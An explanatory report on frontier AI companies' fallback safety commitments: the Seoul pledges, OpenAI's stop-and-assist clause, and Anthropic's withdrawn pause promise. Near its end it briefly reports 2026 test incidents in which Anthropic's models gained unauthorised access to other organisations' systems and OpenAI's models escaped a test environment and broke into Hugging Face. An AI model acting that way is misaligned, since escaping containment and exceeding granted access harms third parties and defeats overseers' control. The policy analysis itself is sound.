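# What AI developers commit to do if competitors or governments do not cooperate

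## What a fallback commitment is

A fallback commitment is a promise an AI company makes in advance about what it will do if its competitors or governments do not act as its safety plan assumes. These companies are known as frontier developers, the few that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenues above $500 million.

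Many of these companies have published a safety framework, which is a policy that matches model capabilities to the safeguards they require. The capabilities that worry them include helping a novice make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. The safeguards include security against theft of the model, filters on its use, and monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks by December 2025. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

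### If-then commitments

Most of the promises in a safety framework are conditional. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the company will delay release or further development until they are. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. To make that testable, the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no special expertise, and the model would have to give them a better than 10 percent chance of success.

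The "then" part sets two requirements. The company may offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice from it. It must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A company that cannot meet both requirements should not release or keep the model. In practice, that probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, since tests can never fully rule out that a model has the capability.

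People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can sign the same commitment, which is part of its appeal. Those who doubt the models will arrive soon expect it to require little more than some testing.

If-then commitments have already changed what companies do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Those companies had safeguards to apply. A commitment is harder to keep when a company cannot build safeguards in time and its plan requires it to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, and for halting development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025)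 graded the same twelve companies on how firm those conditions are, and none scored above 50 percent. Much of the wording on pauses was qualified with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should act as if they had signed the pause conditions someone would have written in 2020. Those conditions would have included deceptive or misaligned behaviour by an AI, the post argues, and models have since shown something like it. No company signed such conditions, and it is easy to pick them in hindsight. Still, the post is a fair reminder that a condition is easy to ignore if nobody wrote it down.

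### Why the plan depends on others

An if-then commitment covers one company's models, but the public faces risk from every company's models. In a hypothetical case, five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 percent. If one company gives up its business and stops work entirely, the chance falls by less than two percentage points, to 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8 percent.

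A company may also be tempted to drop its own safeguards, because if other developers are careless anyway, doing so adds only a little to the total risk. This increase is usually called marginal risk.

Misuse can make the position worse than the sum suggests, because an attacker needs only one badly guarded model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that strong security measures at one company give limited protection while competitors deploy vulnerable systems. But the sum also leaves out two things that favour restraint. A company well ahead of its rivals may account for most of the risk by itself, and its decision to stop might influence other companies or a government. Both effects are hard to estimate beforehand.

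Economists call this kind of situation a collective action problem, because everyone would be better off if all took care, yet each gains by taking less. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI. Taking care requires money and time, and a company that does so may lose the advantage of being first. Some of the harm from an unsafe system also falls on people who never bought it, so the company does not bear all the harm its carelessness causes. Their argument holds only if being first is valuable, and they admit that it may not be, because latecomers can often free-ride on the leader's research.

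According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose a lot if none do, gain little by cheating, and lose little if they cooperate while others cheat. A fallback commitment most directly affects the last condition. The Carnegie Endowment paper, for instance, suggests that early voluntary commitments could contain "escape clauses" that let a company stop adhering if someone who does not adhere is close to building more capable models. Such a clause limits how much the company can lose by cooperating, but it probably also reduces trust somewhat, since everyone else has to guess when the company will use it.

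A developer has two failures to plan for: rivals may not match its safeguards, and governments may not make them.

There is plenty of evidence that rivals may not cooperate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading companies and found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, with some of them citing competitors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how one laboratory loosening its standards gives the others a market reason to follow.

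Governments' record is more mixed. In September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment paper raised the possibility that policymakers could write regulations from tested if-then commitments in about two years. The US government has since revoked the executive orders that set federal AI safety requirements. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though developers choose their own thresholds, and the European Union has a code of practice that sets criteria for frameworks. Governments can also act abruptly, as when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, within days of its release. None of these measures makes every developer stop at the same threshold.

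A company that has reached a threshold without others' cooperation can respond in several ways. It can pause alone, which removes its own share of the risk regardless of what others do, but sacrifices its market position. It can inform governments, which helps only if some government is able and willing to act on the information. It can warn the public to put pressure on a government that has not acted, though this requires calling its own industry's products dangerous. It can share safety findings, which makes safeguards cheaper for rivals. This should help rivals who don't know how to build safeguards, but do little to change those who are unwilling to use them. Or it can carry on with weaker safeguards, which keeps it in the race and perhaps able to influence how the race goes, but also gives the next company a reason to do the same. A company can combine any of these responses, except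 that it cannot both pause and carry on.

### The five parts of a clause

How much a promise binds depends on five parts of its wording:

- The trigger is the event or finding that brings the promise into force. A trigger about a rival's progress is harder to check than one about the company's own model, because the company has to know what the rival has.
- The action is what the company must then do. "Will halt" and "may consider halting" are different promises.
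- Someone has to judge whether the trigger has occurred. Stelling and colleagues found that the final word typically rests with the company's own executives.
- The exit condition is the state of affairs in which the promise stops applying. A company's freedom to rewrite its own framework works as a second exit, whether or not the clause mentions it.
- The last part is what happens if the company breaks the promise. Often the answer is bad publicity. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the rule covers, and Stelling and colleagues add that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

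Developers often leave out parts of a fallback commitment. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported being able to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute objected that these calls did not define what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would decide. The calls also applied only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms, and no company had committed to go first.

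### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The broadest promise developers have made on this subject dates from 21 May 2024, when an AI summit opened in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to it. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu.ai, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

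Paragraph IV of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, commits the organisations, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can bring its risks under the thresholds.

The promised action is strong, since it covers development as well as release and contains no "may". The other parts are weaker. The trigger depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The company may go ahead only if the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds, but it makes that assessment itself and must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. The promise stops applying once safeguards bring the risk back under the threshold. A company may also change its approach as the science develops, if it publishes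 its reasons. The commitments are voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for breaking them.

The promise to halt does not depend on what competitors or governments do. Read literally, it obliges a company to stop even if no other company does. Some of those who welcomed it doubted that this would be enough. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio praised the promise but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, said that no single country or company could achieve AI safety alone.

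The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed had published one by late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with nothing published (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu), while IBM and Samsung had published a different kind of document. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a framework.

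According to METR, Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI signed a commitment not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain, but then published frameworks with no conditions for halting development.

Commitments can also depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets a company define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or "other relevant risk factors", which could include what competitors already offer. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors' models or tie safeguards to competitors' behaviour. Under such a framework, when one company lowers its standards, the next can lower its own and still claim to have added almost no risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has raised the opposite worry, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors go ahead with fewer safeguards.

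## OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing and assist a rival

In 2018, OpenAI published a Charter in which it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race, with no time for adequate safety precautions. The promise, usually known as the stop-and-assist clause, depends entirely on a competitor's progress, whereas under the later Seoul commitments a company should halt regardless of what its competitors do.

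The promise was odd for a company, but OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Under the Charter, that mission is fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else achieve it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign over the company's later restructuring, quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman making the same point, that the goal is not for OpenAI to be the one that builds AGI.

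### What the clause requires

The promise applies only if the other project is value-aligned and safety-conscious and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI gave detail only on closeness, offering the example that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Judging this requires OpenAI to forecast a rival's progress from outside, when the best evidence is probably in models the rival has not released.

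"Before we do" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the rival gets within two years of AGI before OpenAI does, or that the rival will probably build AGI first. In a close race, both companies could have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and the promise could then apply under one reading but not the other.

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but gives no test for whether a system meets this definition. It does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". A value-aligned project might be one that shares OpenAI's mission, or one whose AI systems reliably act on human values. A safety-conscious project might need a record of delaying releases, or only a published policy. "Project" is broad enough to include a government programme or a foreign company.

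OpenAI made a firm promise by writing "we commit", but it left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", which also require the rival's consent. To stop competing could mean ending the training of frontier models or withdrawing ChatGPT from sale. Assistance could mean providing staff, computing power, safety research or the models themselves. OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause more narrowly, as being about helping other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them".

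The Charter does not specify who decides whether the promise applies, which leaves the decision to OpenAI's leaders. It also has no exit condition, so it is unclear what OpenAI should do if the rival falls behind or drops its safeguards after OpenAI has joined it. The Charter sets no penalty for ignoring the promise.

### The case for stepping aside

A race is probably most dangerous near the end, when each company has the most to gain from skipping a test. If the runner-up drops out at that point, the leader can slow down with less fear of losing. A unilateral pause also removes one competitor, but under OpenAI's promise, its researchers and computers would also help make the leader's system safer. Because OpenAI would step aside only for a careful project, the promise also avoids the usual objection to pausing alone, which is that someone more reckless may take the lead.

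In the earlier example of five equally risky developers, one developer's exit cut the yearly risk from about 9.6 percent to 7.8 percent. If its help also halves the leader's risk, from 2 percent to 1 percent, the total falls to 1 − 0.98³ × 0.99, or about 6.8 percent. But the help could increase the risk if the leader used it mainly to go faster. Most of the remaining risk in this example comes from the three developers who continue as before, so the clause would reduce risk much more if two companies were far ahead of everyone else.

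The promise might also help before anyone invokes it. A leading developer that expected OpenAI to stop competing would have less to lose by taking its time, which is one of the conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues identified. But this works only if the developer believes the promise, so it matters whether OpenAI still stands by it.

### Whether the clause still stands

The clause once had some legal backing. The operating agreement of OpenAI's former commercial arm placed the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit, as Not For Private Gain pointed out during the restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The proposal did not mention the Charter.

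The attorneys general of California and Delaware let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025, in return for 20 concessions. One of them, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is that the new company (the PBC) will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

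Sources differ on how far the clause binds OpenAI. The summary of *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer from November 2025, describes it as still binding. Whitmer himself was more guarded, and said he would have liked to see some of the Charter in the new company's certificate of incorporation. The statement he co-wrote for Not For Private Gain says that the clause would have to be in that certificate to bind the company legally, and that the certificate does not include it.

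The agreement with California has legal force. A San Francisco court settles disputes under it, and neither side can end it alone. The attorneys general also have standing that ordinary critics lack. According to Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

But OpenAI's only clear obligation to California regarding the Charter is to publish it. An attorney general could argue that a company must also act on the principles it "will use", and OpenAI could reply that the Charter is on its website. The agreement requires 21 days' notice before OpenAI's nonprofit consents to certain changes, including a change in the company's mission but not a change to the Charter.

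OpenAI's leaders have said little about the clause since. In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles*, and stopping to assist a rival was not among them. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* called this a "180-degree shift", which is probably too strong, because Altman did not withdraw the Charter. He also expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, though a company can collaborate with a rival and still compete with it. Altman promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain in the post what has become of this one.

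A different AGI clause, in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest outside investor, did end that month. Under that clause, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Its end did not affect the Charter. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes in the clause's wording from 2019 until it lapsed.

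As of September 2026, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the stop-and-assist clause, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The campaign asked OpenAI to confirm in its upcoming first annual report on its mission that it remained committed to the clause, and to describe what it had done to prepare. It had asked for similar details in November 2025. It did not ask OpenAI to step aside either time.

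### Objections to the clause

To act on its promise, OpenAI would have to declare that a competitor is both ahead of it and trustworthy, which would greatly harm its own business. That gives it a strong incentive not to reach this conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, presents the model as the most intelligent and best-aligned in the world. A company that believes this about its own model is unlikely to decide that it should help a competitor.

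One possible judge is the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which can halt model releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested delays twice, but delaying a product is a much smaller decision than ceasing to compete. 80,000 Hours described the committee as four part-time volunteers, three of whom also sit on the company's board, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff.

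Investors are another obstacle. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that after the restructuring, the nonprofit owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft owned 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If it stopped competing, much of that value would probably disappear. The nonprofit would lose too, because its grants depend on its stake, worth close to $200 billion.

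The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI requires the company's board to consider only the mission, and not the interests of stockholders, on "safety and security issues". The stop-and-assist clause is in the Charter's section on long-term safety, so there is a good argument that this rule covers it. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never publicly described how it interprets "safety and security issues". Shareholders can also push back by removing up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months with a two-thirds vote.

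Even a sincere attempt to help could put too much power in one place. The same Charter commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and adding its staff and computers to the leading project might do that. An OpenAI executive who did not want to help could therefore cite the Charter. In *Our principles*, Altman opposed a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports a similar warning from August. If OpenAI shared only safety research, as the 2023 essay suggests, the leader would gain less power, though it would still have one fewer competitor.

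Competition law may also be a problem. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI could probably stop competing on its own without much legal risk. Under the Charter, however, OpenAI would settle the details in agreements with rivals, and a signed agreement to stop competing looks much more like what antitrust law forbids.

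### Applying the clause in late 2026

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, because its models compete closely with OpenAI's. In September 2026, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* found OpenAI's model better at operating ordinary software and Anthropic's better at long tasks that use many tools.

Forecasts differ on whether Anthropic is close to AGI, but OpenAI would have trouble denying that it is. Not For Private Gain cites an August interview in which Altman said he expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. If OpenAI is months away and Anthropic's models are about as good, Anthropic very likely has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. The main doubt is whether the system Altman has in mind would meet the Charter's demanding definition.

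It is much harder to show that Anthropic will build AGI first. It is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, which is not a clear lead. Unreleased models could change this assessment, but outsiders cannot compare them, so on the public evidence this condition is not met. The clause is also awkward because it does not apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest.

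It is arguable whether Anthropic is value-aligned and safety-conscious. It has a published safety framework, but it has weakened its pledge to pause, and its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. OpenAI's record has similar faults. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, which Not For Private Gain calls arguably the most serious of the year's incidents. OpenAI would find it hard to set a standard that it passes and Anthropic fails. If the leader were a careless company, the clause would not apply, and OpenAI would turn to its Preparedness Framework, which has a separate provision for rivals that release risky models.

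The companies also have no agreement on what assistance would involve, and their recent history is not encouraging. In 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on a much more modest plan for each company to test the other's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed.

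## Anthropic's promise to pause and why it was withdrawn

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause training or hold back a release if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise never forced a pause. Anthropic withdrew it in version 3.0 of the policy, arguing that the world could end up less safe if Anthropic stopped while competitors carried on.

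### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would count as ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test whether an AI could copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required its own safeguards. At ASL-3, for example, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights well enough that terrorists and criminal hackers were unlikely to steal them.

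Anthropic committed, in bold type on the second page, to pause scaling or hold back new models if it could scale faster than it could meet the safety requirements for the relevant level. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms.

The trigger was a test result. Anthropic would test for next-level abilities every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better techniques) grew fourfold. It wanted the tests to go off early, and aimed for a sixfold margin between a positive result and real danger. After a positive result, the next step depended on the safeguards against theft and escape:

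- If they were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
- If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate how dangerous the model was.
- If the investigation showed that the test had been too cautious, it would write a better test, update the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.
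- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

A pause could therefore end if the safeguards were ready or the alarm was false, and Anthropic would judge whether either was true. Its board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. There was no penalty for breaking the promise, though a designated employee would report any shortcomings to the board every quarter.

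Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to let customers keep using its existing models during one. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two.

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI. A footnote explained that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency in which AI could help with the defence, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as it could.

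### The escape clause of 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the promise but gave the company more ways to avoid a pause. If the ASL-3 safeguards were late, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed too, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, though it thought this would rarely be necessary. It would also pause the training of any new model at least as capable as the one it could not yet secure. That pause would end once security against theft was good enough, even if the safeguards against misuse were not ready.

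In another footnote, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic's own models would then add only a little to the total risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

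This fallback commitment is incomplete. To use it, Anthropic would have to know both what a rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. The footnote sets no limit on how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards and has no provision for restoring them if the rival improves. It also does not specify whom Anthropic would tell about the risk. The public would probably have found out anyway, because Anthropic had promised to publish any change to the policy before it took effect. Anthropic had also promised to notify the US government whenever a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

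The idea came from a tougher clause that METR suggested in 2023, which Holden Karnofsky (2026) quotes in full in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under METR's wording, a company could continue scaling only after exhausting other ways of preventing the risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Under Anthropic's version, the company would lobby afterwards instead of beforehand and would not have to call its own work unsafe.

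Anthropic kept the footnote in two more versions. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) shows that other parts of the policy loosened over the same period. In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold safety margin and replaced fixed tests with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also stopped treating early signs of self-copying as a reason for stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the weights.

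Each change had reasons behind it, and some were good. For instance, testing every three months had left staff with less time to improve the tests. But Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, and a standard doesn't constrain a company much if the company can edit it shortly before having to meet it.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets out the two side by side for each capability threshold, and they differ greatly for the most dangerous models.

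One threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use it, or steal it, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all its important AI development work, test its models for bad behaviour, and publish the results for outside review. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could take all of them and still not meet its own recommendation.

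Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", citing the collective action problem. Its old policy was meant to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other companies did. But Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research or work for the public benefit. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

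In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the matter.
- **Politics.** The US government had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety rules.
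- **Requirements that one company may be unable to meet.** The research organisation RAND considers its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible", and likely to require help from the national security community.

Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected that option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose.

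Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with published safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promised to delay in some narrower cases, depending on what its competitors do.

### The defence

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments. He now works at Anthropic, though he wrote the post in his own name. He argues that the policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards, give regulators something to copy, and create agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a main goal.

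Karnofsky's most important argument is about a "grey zone" in which a developer cannot show that its model is safe but also cannot convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects Anthropic to spend a long time in this zone. He thinks that if it paused there, most people would see the pause as a false alarm, and competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire.

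This is a good argument against pausing at the first sign of trouble, but a weaker one against ever promising to pause. If evidence about dangerous models usually stays ambiguous, a company that waits until it can convince everyone may not pause until after something has gone badly wrong.

Karnofsky also says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were less capable, or safeguards more adequate, than they might be. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause that could have been extremely damaging to the business. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

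People inside a company rarely admit this, and the admission is probably the best evidence in the dispute. But it could support a different remedy. The pressure arose because Anthropic had to judge for itself whether it was required to pause, and pausing would have hurt the company. Anthropic removed the requirement, but it could also have tried to let someone else make the judgment, although Karnofsky says that suitable outside reviewers are hard to find and that giving them so much influence is risky while the practice is new.

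The higher levels also required more than Anthropic could do. People generally understood them to require security against state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without a pause, potentially of several years, or something equally restrictive. He says staff no longer felt the urgency they had felt about ASL-3, because the goal seemed out of reach. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and says a runner goes faster when chasing a personal record than a world record.

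Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause. He has a private document on the circumstances that would call for one, but has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had made a binding commitment to pause.

### The criticism

Few of the critics thought Anthropic should pause simply because it had said it would. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thanks the company for announcing the change early instead of quietly breaking the promise later. But he objects that some people who worried about AI had accepted Anthropic's place in the race because it had promised to stop under certain conditions. Even if keeping such a promise would be a mistake, breaking it makes later promises by Anthropic and other laboratories less credible.

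Mowshowitz also thinks the change was larger than Anthropic suggested. Under the old footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Now it is allowed to cross a threshold first. He expects Anthropic to use other companies' conduct as an excuse to go ahead at almost any level of risk. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that significantly hurts the company.

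Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would look by 2026. He said it was trying to work out which firm commitments would do the most good in worse conditions, and he thought the new ones still had "some heft". Oliver Habryka, who had questioned Anthropic staff about the policy for years, answered that a commitment is not firm if a company is still experimenting with it.

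Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the research organisation GovAI, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They write that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them, and now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They think this makes it more likely that the company will release a model with unacceptable risks.

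Even so, Williams and Freund prefer the new policy to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could admit that it would not pause and offer more transparency instead. They had never thought a pause likely, so they did not think the change had done much harm.

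They still fault Anthropic for setting its own safety goals and grading its own progress on them. They say it could have promised a minimum level of staffing for those goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, be lobbying harder for it.

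A further problem is that Anthropic never invoked the escape clause. Instead, it used its general power to amend the policy, at a time when it said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It therefore never had to meet the clause's requirements to warn about overall risk and make an extra effort to persuade the government. Karnofsky considered waiting and using the clause later. He decided against it partly because he expected that nobody would be alarmed, and that other companies would learn that they can scrap such promises once they become inconvenient. He may be right about the public reaction, but the warning was the part of the old promise meant to help everyone else, and Anthropic did not replace it with an equally strong one. Under version 3.0, it will acknowledge high absolute risks in its reports and describe its advocacy if it relies on competitors' behaviour to justify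 going ahead, but describing advocacy is a weaker duty than investing heavily in it.

### Whether the old promise was binding

In comments on Karnofsky's post, Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance, and that they encouraged him to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Some also told him that they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not achieve it. Habryka says he told them this level of security was unachievable and that most of them dismissed him. Karnofsky's account of the higher safety levels suggests that Habryka was right.

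Most of these conversations were private, but Mowshowitz reprints a public one. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the bold sentence from the second page, and called the complaint lazy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and that he had never said they would not move.

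Whether the text supports Habryka depends on what "binding" means. It fully supports him if "binding" means that Anthropic had stated when it would pause. The 2023 policy has a trigger, a required action and conditions for resuming, and few other companies have published anything as specific.

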